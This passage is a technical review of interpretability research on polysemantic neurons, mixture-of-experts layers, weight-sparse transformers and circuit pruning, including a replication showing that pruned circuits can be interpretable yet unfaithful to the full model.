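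These neurons have positive biases, which keep their values above zero, where ReLU changes nothing. The group therefore behaves almost like a single matrix that maps the 512 features to the 512 outputs. The matrix's rank is at most 64 because everything passes through 64 numbers. Within that limit, it comes close to copying its input. Its singular values, which measure how much a matrix stretches different directions, were all either zero or between 0.99 and 1.03.

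If the matrix is a projection onto 64 dimensions, its diagonal entries add up to 64. Over 512 features, that is an average of 64/512 = 0.125 each, so the group should add about an eighth of a feature's strength to its output. Jermyn and colleagues measured slopes mostly between 0.09 and 0.16.

This small addition corrects for the thresholds. A monosemantic neuron with a threshold of 0.4 outputs nothing for a signal of 0.3, but the best estimate of the feature's value is slightly above zero because the feature might be present. The polysemantic group raises the estimate a little, in proportion to the signal. When a feature has two monosemantic neurons, the second improves the estimate for strong signals, which are unlikely to be interference.

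None of these 65 neurons means anything by itself, but a simple description of the group predicts what they add to the output. So a circuit can contain polysemantic neurons and still be readable. However, Jermyn and colleagues could not explain the networks in which most neurons were polysemantic, even though they knew every feature.

### Sharing a neuron by accident

*Incidental polysemanticity* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2023) describes how features can come to share neurons by chance, even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. The network in the paper has n features and m ≥ n hidden neurons, and computes ReLU(WWᵀx), where row i of W gives the weights of feature i on the m neurons. Each training input contains exactly one feature, and an L1 penalty of strength λ favours sparse activations.

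Ignoring interference between features, and leaving out a constant factor, each nonzero weight w in row i changes in size at the rate

(1 − ‖W_i‖²)|w| − λ

The first term makes large weights grow faster than small ones, while the second shrinks them all by the same amount. Weights above λ/(1 − ‖W_i‖²) therefore grow, and the rest shrink. As the row approaches length 1, this threshold rises and more weights shrink to zero until only one is left, most often the one that happened to be largest at the start.

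In a layer with n features and m neurons, the probability that two features have their largest initial weight on the same neuron is 1/m. There are about n²/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of collisions is about n²/(2m). In half of these, the two weights have the same sign, so the features interfere and training removes at least one of them from the neuron. In the other half, the weights have opposite signs, so the neuron goes to +1 for one feature and −1 for the other. The ReLU on the output removes the negative value, so the network makes no error and training does not separate the features. About n²/(4m) neurons therefore remain shared.

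For 256 features, the formula gives:

| Hidden neurons | Expected number of shared neurons |
|---|---|
| 256 | 64 |
| 1,024 | 16 |
| 4,096 | 4 |
| 16,384 | 1 |

Experiments with 256 to 4,096 neurons agreed well with the formula. To avoid accidental sharing of neurons between features, a layer's width has to grow roughly with the square of the number of features, which is impractical for a large model. Having as many neurons as features would be enough if a shortage of neurons were the only problem.

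The estimate assumes that features never occur together. If two features that share a neuron are present at equal strength, +1 and −1 cancel and the network misses both, so more varied data would favor giving them separate neurons. The hidden neurons must also be able to take negative values, which a ReLU would prevent. This may be why Jermyn's networks could give nearly every feature its own neuron with only twice as many neurons as features. The gated neurons in recent language models can be negative, and Arora and colleagues found one that fits this pattern, positive on "it" and negative on Russian nouns, though whether it arose by chance is unknown.

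Ordinary training rarely uses an L1 penalty, but the penalty is not the only possible cause of polysemanticity. A later workshop paper by Lecomte and colleagues, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, also considers noise in the neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that seeing a neuron respond to several features does not reveal why it does so. Demonstrating superposition requires recovering more features from a layer than the layer has dimensions.

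If features share a neuron by accident, changing the training may work better than adding neurons. Lecomte and colleagues suggest copying a shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and training further. The copies might then become different and each represent one feature, but this is only a proposal.

### Letting a router choose the neurons

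A mixture-of-experts layer has many neurons but runs only some of them on each token. It replaces an MLP layer with N separate networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token. The layer runs the few experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs:

y = Σ g_i E_i(x)

Here E_i(x) is the output of expert i, and g_i is a weight based on the expert's score. The weight is zero for every expert the router did not choose. Engineers adopted this design to save compute, but it might also reduce superposition, because features in different experts do not interfere unless both experts are active.

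Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this by dividing the toy model of superposition into experts. With 100 features, they compared four networks of equal total size:

| Network | Hidden dimensions in total | Used on each input |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 20 | 20 |
| 4 experts of 5 dimensions, 1 active | 20 | 5 |
| 10 experts of 2 dimensions, 2 active | 20 | 4 |
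| 20 experts of 1 dimension, 5 active | 20 | 5 |

They measure the number of features per dimension. For each expert, they add up the squared lengths of the feature directions and divide by the expert's number of dimensions. They then average over the experts, weighted by how much the network uses each one, with a correction for the number active at once. A value above 1 indicates superposition. The value was highest in the dense network and fell as the number of experts rose.

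The dense network also had the lowest loss at every level of feature sparsity, by about 0.03 to 0.08, although the gap narrowed with more experts. This comparison does not support Chaudhari and colleagues' suggestion that expert layers may make models more interpretable without sacrificing performance, because the networks with less superposition performed worse at equal total size. However, the comparison puts the expert networks at a disadvantage, since they use at most a quarter as many dimensions per input. In smaller tests with two or three features, the researchers matched the number of active dimensions instead. Adding experts then reduced both superposition and average loss, but the networks with experts had more parameters.

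Chaudhari and colleagues use "monosemantic" to mean free of superposition. The experts' hidden layers have no activation function, so in any expert with more than one dimension, the axes can rotate freely. The experiment therefore does not test whether individual neurons become readable.

Having enough dimensions in total did not guarantee separation either. In another test, 100 features shared ten experts of ten dimensions each. Across 100 training runs, 461 of the 1,000 experts had no feature free of superposition. Initializing the router to assign each expert a different set of features reduced this to 335. Superposition probably persisted because the router sends whole inputs, not single features, so one expert has to reconstruct every feature present. A network could avoid this with a separate expert for every possible combination of active features, but with 100 features and up to five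 active at once, it would need about 75 million experts.

### Experts in language models

Some designers have increased the number of experts specifically to make models easier to understand or edit. One example is Monet, which Park and colleagues developed in 2024. Chaudhari and colleagues write that Monet has about as many experts as a vocabulary has entries, and that people can edit its capabilities by controlling which experts are active. They criticise such work for focusing more on editing than on how the experts represent features. A successful edit would show that a capability depends on certain experts, but those experts could still contain polysemantic neurons.

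In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) studied the neurons inside experts directly, using 12 existing language models. For each of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or a piece of LaTeX notation, they chose the neuron whose average activation differed most between tokens with and without the concept. They then trained a simple classifier on that neuron alone, tested it on held-out tokens, and repeated this with up to 64 neurons. If the classifier does almost as well with one neuron as with 64, the model has concentrated the concept in that neuron.

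Herbst and colleagues compared mixture-of-experts models with dense models that use a similar number of parameters per token. The experts did better in every category of concept, and the gap was largest with a single neuron, where the experts often scored almost perfectly. To test whether total size explained this, they compared OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters and uses 1 billion per token, with the dense 7-billion-parameter OLMo. OLMoE still did clearly better. Models that activate a smaller share of their experts also tended to score higher, though these models differ in other ways too.

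The method gives the experts two advantages. First, the researchers tested each expert only on the tokens the router sent to it. This is a reasonable way to study an expert, but the router has already done part of the classification. A neuron that responds to both closing brackets and German verbs would appear to detect only brackets if its expert never received any German. Second, they reported the best result over all layers and experts, which gives a mixture-of-experts model many more chances to score well.

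A high score also shows only that one neuron is enough to detect a concept, and that neuron may respond to other things too. The result is good evidence that experts concentrate concepts in fewer neurons, but weaker evidence that these neurons are monosemantic.

### One linear neuron per expert

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, makes the experts as small as possible. In his layer, called sgatlin, each expert is a single neuron without an activation function:

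y = Σ g_i w_i^out (w_i^in · z)

The vector z is the layer's input. Each chosen neuron takes the dot product of z with one direction, w_i^in, multiplies the result by its gating weight g_i, and outputs it along another direction, w_i^out. For fixed gating weights, the layer multiplies z by a fixed matrix. It is still nonlinear overall because the gating weights depend on z.

Scoring every neuron separately would take a lot of computation, so the gating network computes two short lists of scores and gives each neuron one entry from each list. 200 scores are enough to rank 10,000 neurons. The layer has 16 sets of neurons and chooses eight neurons from each. With 10,000 neurons per set, one of the sizes in Schug's experiments, each token uses 128 of 160,000 neurons, or 0.08%.

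Schug compared sgatlin with an ordinary mixture-of-experts layer, two kinds of dense layer, and PEER, an earlier design with one nonlinear neuron per expert. He trained them at four levels of compute, using the same amount of arithmetic for every design at each level, and measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the cross-entropy loss. Sgatlin was competitive at all four levels. He had chosen the training settings using a dense model, so they probably did not favour his design. However, sgatlin has many more parameters for the same amount of arithmetic, and equal arithmetic does not mean equal training time on current hardware.

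Removing the activation function lowered perplexity. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, sgatlin reached 18.2 without one, compared with 20.6 to 21.1 when Schug added any of three standard activation functions. Choosing which neurons to run seems to provide enough nonlinearity.

He also studied interpretability in a much smaller model, with four layers, trained on simple children's stories. He used each token's gating weights to identify its circuit, then looked for tokens in other stories with similar weights. The circuit for "dog" was close to those for other animals, such as "kitten" and "bunny", and the circuit for the name "Max" was close to those for other names. The circuit for "wore" had no close neighbours, and the nearest ones seemed unrelated.

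Schug also tested whether these circuits affect the model's answers. He took pairs of prompts such as "The turtle was", which the model should complete with "slow", and replaced the gating weights for the first prompt with those for the second. He measured how far the model's preference moved towards the second prompt's answer, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (a complete switch). The effects were moderate, and were larger when he replaced the weights at the noun than at the last word, which suggests that the model retrieves the fact at the noun.

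Schug did not run the interpretability tests on a dense model or an ordinary mixture of experts for comparison, and the activations of those models might also be similar for "dog" and "kitten". The tests also concern combinations of neurons, so they do not show whether any single neuron is monosemantic. The experiments provide much stronger evidence that sgatlin uses compute efficiently than that it is easier to interpret.

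## Training with most connections set to zero

Training can determine which connections survive, whereas Jermyn and colleagues removed them at random. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained whole language models this way in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025, and at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026). They reasoned that a neuron with only a few connections has little capacity for unrelated jobs, and that spreading one concept over many neurons would use up connections the network needs elsewhere.

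### Keeping only the largest weights

The models resemble GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions. They learn to predict the next token of Python code that the team generated with larger language models. Of the 35 billion tokens, 10 billion come from code that is deliberately simple and repetitive.

At each training step, a standard optimiser adjusts every weight. The training program then keeps the k weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the others to zero. If k is 2, a matrix with the entries 0.9, −0.1, 0.3 and −0.7 keeps only 0.9 and −0.7. A deleted connection can come back, because the optimiser still updates its weight, and a large enough update puts that weight back among the top k.

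The number k starts at the full size of the matrix and falls steadily over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. Every matrix, including the token embeddings, ends up with the same share of nonzero weights, about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The program also makes the activations mildly sparse by keeping the largest quarter of the values at several points in each layer and setting the rest to zero.

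There are two exceptions. Each neuron keeps at least four nonzero weights, so that fewer neurons drop out of the network. The models also have one dense table that scores every next token based only on the current token, so the sparse weights don't need to store common pairs of tokens. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, but a person can look up what any entry means.

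Much of the recipe came from trial and error. The team kept a bug that made the embeddings and biases sparse too abruptly, because fixing it made the models very slightly worse.

The zeros also give the residual stream a privileged basis, which it lacks in an ordinary transformer. This is because rotating a sparse matrix makes many of its zeros nonzero. For example, a 45° rotation turns a row with the weights (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71), which has two connections instead of one. Almost every rotation of a sparse model would therefore break the limit on nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues call each coordinate of the stream a channel.

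### Finding the circuit for a task

The team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must close a list with one bracket or two, depending on how deeply the list is nested. In a third, it must keep track of whether a variable holds a set or a string, because Python adds to them in different ways.

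For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest part of the model that could do it. They divided the model into nodes, which are single neurons, single channels inside an attention head, and single channels of the residual stream at the points where a layer reads or writes them. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. Pruning replaces the activation x_i of each node with

m_i x_i + (1 − m_i) μ_i

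where m_i is 1 if the node stays and 0 if it goes, and μ_i is the node's average activation over the training text. A deleted node therefore still outputs a constant, but it no longer carries information about the input. This is called mean ablation.

Trying every combination of nodes would be impossible, so the researchers trained the mask. Each m_i is 1 when a corresponding number τ_i is positive, and 0 otherwise. An optimiser adjusts these numbers to reduce the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes kept, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The step from 0 to 1 has no slope to follow, so the optimiser uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve instead. The same mask applies to every prompt and every token position, so the circuit has to work for the whole task.

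The researchers then took the smallest circuit that reached a task loss of 0.15. The loss is −ln p, so this means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. Guessing between two answers would give a loss of 0.69. For each model and task, an automatic search made 256 pruning runs with different settings. The pruned models were often over- or underconfident, so the researchers also rescaled their final scores, though they say it is unclear whether this is principled.

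They measured the size of a circuit by its number of edges and took the geometric mean over the 20 tasks. The roughly sixteenfold difference in circuit size between sparse and dense models with comparable pretraining loss held at every target loss they tried, not just at 0.15. When they instead deleted the circuit and left the rest of the model intact, performance on the task fell severely, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient.

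However, the edge count probably exaggerates the difference. Pruning removes nodes, so every nonzero weight between two surviving nodes counts as part of the circuit, even if it contributes nothing to the task. If ten channels feed ten neurons, a dense model has 100 edges between them, while a sparse model with four incoming weights per neuron has at most 40. Some edges in the dense circuits may be unnecessary, and a method that pruned edges directly could remove them. Gao and colleagues agree that pruning edges would be better, but say they pruned nodes because it was computationally simpler.

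Mean ablation is also a fairly lenient test. A stricter test replaces each deleted node's activation with its activation on a different text, since an irrelevant node could take any of its usual values without affecting the answer. In early experiments, the team found this test much harder to pass.

### More neurons, fewer connections each

Setting more of a model's weights to zero without changing its size shrinks its circuits but raises its pretraining loss. Widening the model improves this trade-off. For a given number of nonzero weights, wider models had both lower loss and smaller circuits. The researchers tested this with the number of layers fixed, varying the total number of parameters from 7.4 million to 1.9 billion and the number of nonzero weights from 0.9 million to 14.8 million.

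The effect on circuits makes sense once one counts the connections of a single neuron. An MLP neuron has one possible incoming weight and one possible outgoing weight for every dimension of the residual stream. Doubling the width of the model doubles this number. It also doubles the number of neurons, so there are four times as many possible weights in total, and the share that can be nonzero falls to a quarter. The neuron ends up with half as many connections. With some round numbers chosen for illustration:

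| Width of the residual stream | Possible connections per neuron | Share of weights kept | Connections per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1,024 | 1 in 16 | 64 |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | 1 in 64 | 32 |
| 2,048 | 4,096 | 1 in 256 | 16 |
| 4,096 | 8,192 | 1 in 1,024 | 8 |

The loss falls because the wider model can do anything the narrower one can with the same number of nonzero weights, and those weights can go in many more places. Both the pattern of connections and their strengths carry information.

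Jermyn and colleagues proposed the same remedy, using more neurons than the task seems to need, but here the number of nonzero weights does not grow with the width. More training lowered the pretraining loss but tended to make the circuits larger.

### A circuit that closes quotation marks

A small circuit can still be hard to understand, so the team worked out three circuits by hand, in two models, spending about a day on each. The team chose circuits that looked simple, so these probably show the method at its best.

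The simplest one closes strings. In this task, the string begins right after an opening parenthesis, as in print("hello"), and the parenthesis and the quotation mark form one token. The model has to predict the matching quotation mark and closing parenthesis. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

| Step | Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| The earliest MLP layer reads channels 205 and 207 | 2 | 0 |
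| One neuron detects an opening double quote, another an opening single quote | 2 | 2 |
| Both neurons write to channels 985 and 460 | 2 | 4 |
| An attention head in layer 10 reads channels 985 and 460 | 2 | 0 |
| The head forms a query, a key and a value | 3 | 2 |
| The head writes to channel 83 | 1 | 1 |

At the opening quote, channel 985 is positive for either kind of quotation mark, so it marks the start of a string. Channel 460 is positive for a double quote and negative for a single quote, so it indicates the kind. In effect, channel 985 holds the sum of the double-quote and single-quote detectors, and channel 460 holds their difference.

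The attention head then moves this information to the end of the string. It computes a query at the current position and a key at each position it can attend to. The product of the query and a key is that position's score, and a softmax turns the scores into shares of attention. Here the key comes from channel 985 and the query is a positive constant, so the score is high at the opening quote and close to zero everywhere else. If the score were 6 at the opening quote and 0 at twenty other tokens, the opening quote would get e⁶ / (e⁶ + 20) = 403 / 423, or 95%, of the attention.

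The value the head moves comes from channel 460. If this value is 1 for a double quote and −1 for a single quote, the head adds about 0.95 or −0.95 to channel 83 at the current position. A positive number there makes a closing double quote more likely, and a negative number a closing single quote.

To check this account, the researchers replaced the query with a constant throughout the training text, which raised the loss by 0.000026 per token. Removing the query altogether raised it by 0.000147. So the query is not exactly constant, but treating it as constant raises the loss only slightly. They also found that on ordinary code outside the task, the head's output in channel 83 was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero outside strings. They say they picked this node as a good example and that others are less monosemantic.

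The two neurons, the query–key channel and the value channel together have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could find this circuit by following the connections, without knowing the task in advance.

### A circuit that counts brackets, and how to fool it

The bracket circuit is a better test because the researchers used it to predict mistakes they had not yet seen. The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three channels, and an attention head in layer 2 sums these channels to compute its value. The head's query is almost zero, so every position gets nearly the same score and the head averages the value over the text so far. If k of the n tokens so far are opening brackets, the result is proportional to k/n. The head writes this result to channel 1249, which serves as a measure of nesting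 depth.

A second head, in layer 4, turns this number into a yes-or-no answer. It uses the depth as its query, and its softmax includes an attention sink, an extra term that absorbs attention without adding anything to the head's output. When the depth is low, nearly all the attention goes to the sink and the head outputs almost nothing. When the depth is high enough, the other scores exceed the sink's, and the head outputs a signal to close two brackets.

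An average is a poor way to count, as some illustrative numbers show. Suppose the second head's threshold is at 0.15:

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One bracket (right) |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets (right) |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | Two brackets (wrong) |
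| Longer nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | One bracket (wrong) |

The unpruned model made both mistakes. It closed a flat list with two brackets when a comment contained an unmatched opening bracket. When the researchers made a nested list longer, the activation of channel 1249 and the probability of the correct answer both fell, until a single bracket became the more likely output. If understanding is judged by how well it predicts behaviour on new inputs, this is the paper's strongest evidence that a person has understood one of the circuits.

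The ICML version of the paper adds that dense models of similar ability also get the nesting wrong in long lists. This suggests that they may count brackets in a similar way to the sparse model, in which case a sparse model would be a useful guide to dense ones. But a dense model could make this mistake for other reasons, and nobody traced its circuit to check.

The simplified description of the bracket circuit also omits some of its components. The researchers removed 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 neurons in layer 7 that seemed redundant, and scaled up other activations to compensate. They warn that such rescaling can hide superposition. In one check, they replaced layer 3's contribution to channel 1249 with a multiple of layer 2's. The loss rose by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they deleted the contribution, so layer 3 seems mainly to amplify what layer 2 computed.

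The third circuit tracks whether a variable named "current" is a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the token where the program gives it a value. Later, a second head uses the name to find that token and copies the type to the token the model is processing. The researchers present this account more tentatively, based on inspecting the circuit.

### Limits of the method

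The biggest drawback is that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a dense model of the same capability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and zeros scattered through a matrix break up the blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units that multiply blocks can do about 989 trillion operations per second, while everything else on the chip can do about 60 trillion. Training does not save much arithmetic either, because the optimiser still computes an update for every weight, including the ones that are zero.

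Gao and colleagues expect some improvements, but they think these sparse models are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones. They have not scaled beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. In a short summary of the work, Gao writes that the method will probably never produce frontier models directly. He hopes instead for a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

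Some nodes also remain polysemantic. Especially in the harder tasks, a concept is often still spread over several nodes that serve other functions too, although much less than in dense models. The researchers suggest this may be because a little superposition among small groups of nodes is useful to the model, or because the models are still too narrow, with thousands of nodes in a layer compared with the millions of directions in a large sparse autoencoder.

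Most circuits are also hard to find without examples of the task, because their parts have many connections to the rest of the network and researchers need the examples to work out which ones to follow. The parts of the variable-type circuit have 100 such connections. Those of the bracket circuit have 283, and the parts that the researchers left out of its description have another 1,217. Only the quotation-mark circuit seems simple enough to trace from its connections alone. The weights of the other two can't yet be read on their own the way the tables of a one-layer attention model can.

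Another difficulty is that the strength of a node's activation often matters, not just whether the node is active, as with nesting depth. The team tested this by restricting every node in a circuit to two values. The circuits could still do many of the tasks, though the results were noisy. Circuits generally worked better under this restriction when the model had more nonzero weights, but models with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits, so the sparsest model is not the most interpretable by every measure.

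### Linking a sparse model to a dense one

Sparse models need too much compute to replace dense ones, so the team also tried using them to explain an existing dense model. They trained a sparse model alongside it, with translators called bridges between the two before every attention layer and every MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder, which turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which does the reverse.

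Training the bridges adds three terms to the sparse model's usual loss. The first is the squared error of the translations in both directions. For the second, the dense model processes the text up to some layer, a bridge translates the result, and the sparse model completes the run. The final prediction has to match the dense model's. The third does the same in the opposite direction. These terms push the sparse model to perform the same computation as the dense one at each layer, not just to give similar final answers. Each run switches models only once, because training on every possible mix of the two would take too much compute. A four-layer transformer has eight attention and MLP layers in total, and each could come from either model, which gives 2⁸ = 256 combinations.

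The researchers tested the bridges on a four-layer dense model. In the linked sparse model, they found a channel that encoded whether a quotation mark was single or double. They measured the difference in the channel's value between a prompt with a single quote and one with a double quote, translated that difference through the bridge, and added it to the dense model's activations. This steeply raised the probability that the dense model would close a double-quoted string with a single quote. The second test used a channel that responds to lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except", which must end in a colon. Editing this channel made the dense model more likely to put an incorrect colon after "return True", though the effect was weaker.

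These edits show that a readable channel in the sparse model corresponds to a direction that affects the dense model's behavior, but not that the dense model computes or uses this direction through the same connections. Researchers can also find directions that steer a model without training a second one, so the bridges are worth training only if they help explain the dense model's circuit. Gao and colleagues tested only two channels, which they chose by hand, and describe the results as preliminary.

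### Splitting the weights of a finished model

It may be possible to get sparse connections without training a new model at all. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace a weight matrix W of a finished model with the product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ AB

This puts a new layer of units between the input and the output of W. Unit i takes the dot product of the input h with column i of A, multiplies row i of B by the result, and adds that to the output. Each unit has the same form as one of Schug's linear neurons, except that every unit runs on every input. Because most entries of A and B are zero, each unit reads only some entries of the input and writes to only some entries of the output.

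To find A and B, the method runs text through the model, records the inputs h to the matrix W, and minimises the average squared difference between hW and hAB, with a fixed limit on the total number of nonzero entries in A and B. It alternates between adjusting A with B fixed and adjusting B with A fixed. The researchers can then rank the units by their influence on a task and replace the activations of the less influential ones with their averages, much as in the sparse transformers.

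They first applied this to one MLP matrix in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model. With half as many nonzero entries as the original matrix, the factors raised the model's loss by only 0.0009. Fitting them took about 16,000 tokens of text. The transcoders they used for comparison, which are the trained MLP replacements described earlier, needed about 2 million tokens to do as well.

The circuits also had fewer edges. In one test, the model had to complete a range of years with a later year than the first. A sparser version of the factors, with a quarter as many nonzero entries as the original matrix, needed 12,303 edges to match its unpruned performance, compared with 184,320 for a transcoder. Much of this fifteenfold gap arises because each transcoder feature connects to all 3,072 inputs and all 768 outputs, so 184,320 edges make up just 48 features. The units of the sparser factors have 768 connections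 on average, a fifth as many. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the transcoder, because it raised the model's overall loss by only 0.0005, while the sparser factors raised it by 0.008.

The zeros seem to matter, though, because adding a layer of units in the middle is not enough by itself. Yan and colleagues also split the matrix exactly into dense factors, in two different ways, and both needed more edges than the sparse factors to preserve the same performance.

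The researchers then replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, leaving about 27 million nonzero weights. The small errors in each matrix added up, and the loss reached 3.90. Further training of only the nonzero entries reduced it to 3.44. A sparse model they trained from scratch with almost exactly the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45. The decomposition used about 21 million tokens and the sparse model 2.9 billion, but the first figure excludes the text on which OpenAI originally trained GPT-2.

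On two of four tasks, the circuits from the sparse model and the decomposition were about equally good. On the other two, deleting the sparse model's circuit hardly hurt its performance, or even improved it, while deleting the decomposition's circuit hurt performance as expected. The sparse model was a mild version of Gao and colleagues', so these results don't show that decomposition works as well as their method. About 32% of its weights in the replaced layers were nonzero, compared with 0.1% in theirs. It also had no limit on the number of active units, the researchers evaluated it before its training had finished, and its circuits could include only MLP neurons.

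When a model is trained to be sparse, the limit on connections also shapes the neurons and channels at both ends of each connection, an effect that edge counts don't measure. Decomposition, by contrast, leaves the original model's neurons and residual stream unchanged. A new unit in an MLP matrix may read from only a few hundred neurons, but those neurons can be as polysemantic as before, and the unit writes to channels of a residual stream whose axes have no special meaning.

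Yan and colleagues chose six of the new units for their influence on the task with years, and had a language model label what each responds to, using the 20 passages that activated it most. Four labels concerned numbers, quantities or measurements, one concerned punctuation and one concerned the names of species. The four number-related labels are encouraging for a task about years, but the labelling relies on the strongest activations, as the SoLU ratings did. The factorization can also produce different units, and therefore a different circuit for the same behaviour, if it uses a different sample of text, starting point or number of nonzero entries.

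## Whether the small circuits are the ones the model uses

If the circuit for a behaviour changes with the sample of text or the starting point, it may partly reflect the method that extracted it. The same doubt applies to weight-sparse transformers, in which Gao and colleagues found small circuits that perform a task on their own. They took these as evidence of how the whole model performs the task.

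A pruned circuit performs the task while every other node outputs a constant, which shows what the remaining nodes can do in isolation. Concluding that the full model works the same way requires assuming that the circuit's method existed before pruning, that each node does the same job in the full model as in the circuit, and that the circuit also gives the model's answers on new inputs. Performance collapsed when Gao and colleagues deleted the circuits, so the model does need these nodes, but it could need them for a different method.

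### A replication on simple stories

Jacob Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, put these assumptions to the test. He followed Gao and colleagues' recipe closely and trained four two-layer transformers, each on 2 billion tokens from SimpleStories, a collection of stories in simple English:

| Width of the residual stream | Share of weights kept | Nonzero weights |
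|---|---|---|
| 128 | All (dense) | 1.4 million |
| 1,024 | 1 in 64 | 0.5 million |
| 3,072 | 1 in 200 | 1.3 million |
| 4,096 | 1 in 500 | 0.9 million |

He then pruned the models on three tasks. In the pronoun task, the model continues a prompt like "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she". In the two-name task, it continues "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her", and the correct pronoun matches the name that appears first. In the punctuation task, it predicts whether a sentence ends in a question mark or a full stop.

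On the pronoun and two-name tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models did, and the reduction was smaller. Drori measured circuit size in nodes, so his result doesn't depend on counting edges, which probably exaggerates the sixteenfold difference that Gao and colleagues reported. However, the models differ almost threefold in their number of nonzero weights, which Drori regrets not matching, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of sparsity.

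The circuits also looked readable. In one circuit for the two-name task, an attention head attends mostly to the start of the prompt and picks up the gender of the name there. It writes a positive value to one channel if the name is female, which makes "him" less likely, and a negative value if the name is male.

Drori changed the value that replaces a deleted node's activation from its average to zero, because this usually gave much smaller circuits. This surprised a commenter on his post, who had generally found the opposite in similar experiments.

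### A circuit for a nonsense task

Drori then changed the pronoun task so that the right answer made no sense. The next token had to be "when" after a female name and "is" after a male name, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". A model would not learn this from the stories. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which means the circuit gave the "right" token a probability of about 95%. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

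Deleting nodes can create an ability that the model never had. Another commenter, who had seen similar results with a different method of taking networks apart, suggested that this happens because pruning exploits nodes that cancel each other. Suppose that after a female name, node A adds 5 to the score of "when" and node B subtracts 5. In the full model, the name has no effect on this score. If pruning keeps A and deletes B, the score rises by 5 after every female name. There are also about 10⁸⁷ ways to choose 30 nodes out of 10,000, so pruning has a great many combinations to search. Drori cites earlier work in which similar masks made networks with *random* weights perform well on vision tasks.

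A third commenter objected that finding a usable screw by searching through enough random scraps of metal doesn't make the shape of a screw uninformative. The objection is fair, because the nonsense task does not show that the circuits for real tasks are inventions. The real task also needed only a third as many nodes, so size is somewhat informative. But a low loss on 30 nodes is weak evidence by itself. A small circuit is more convincing if it is much smaller than circuits for nonsense tasks of the same form.

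### Nodes that do a different job after pruning

The circuits for real tasks had problems too. One pronoun circuit uses a single attention head in the second layer. In the full model, the last token attends strongly to the name through this head. The circuit contains none of the head's query or key nodes, so in the circuit the head averages over the whole prompt, like the first head in the bracket circuit.

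The circuit still works because the value nodes it kept respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so their average over the prompt contains little except the name. Someone who read only the circuit would conclude that the head does not need to look for the name, but finding the name is an important part of what the head does in the full model.

Other nodes changed their meaning, which is possible because a node's activation depends on the nodes that feed it, and pruning removes most of those. Drori gives three examples:

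| Circuit | Node's activation in the circuit | Node's activation in the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Two names | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| Two names | At the last token, shows the gender of the first name | At the last token, does not depend on the first name |
| Punctuation | Negative on questions, near zero elsewhere | At the last token, does not predict whether the sentence is a question |

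The node in the first row may not have changed much, because its value is higher for male names than for female ones in both cases, so a later node could still determine the gender from it. The other two nodes are a more serious problem, because in the full model they do not carry the information that the circuit uses them for, so they cannot serve the same function there.

### Right answers from the wrong rule

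A circuit can also copy the model's answers on the pruning prompts and follow a different rule. In Drori's two-name task, the pruning prompts always contained one male and one female name. Two rules fit such prompts equally well, but they disagree when both names have the same gender:

| Prompt | Match the first name | Opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|
| when leo went to the shop, mia urged | him | him |
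| when leo went to the shop, peter urged | him | her |

The full model with a width of 3,072 gave the right pronoun an average probability of 89% on prompts with opposite genders and 81% on prompts with the same gender, so it must mostly use the first name. Drori pruned this model 100 times, varying only the random starting point and the order of the data, and 77 runs reached a loss below 0.15, Gao and colleagues' target. Many of these 77 circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, so they implemented only the wrong rule. Others handled the same prompts well.

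Adding same-gender examples to the prompts would rule out the wrong rule, but someone would have to think of that rule in advance. In a less familiar task, nobody may know which rules to exclude. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports a similar failure, in which a circuit agreed with its network on all the data used for extraction but failed on a single held-out input. In some cases, exact agreement required keeping almost the entire network.

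Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit did better on this kind of test, because it predicted mistakes that the unpruned model then made. Drori's results are therefore a reason to doubt circuits that nobody has checked this way, including most of those Gao and colleagues used to calculate their average circuit size.

### How the final LayerNorm helps a small circuit

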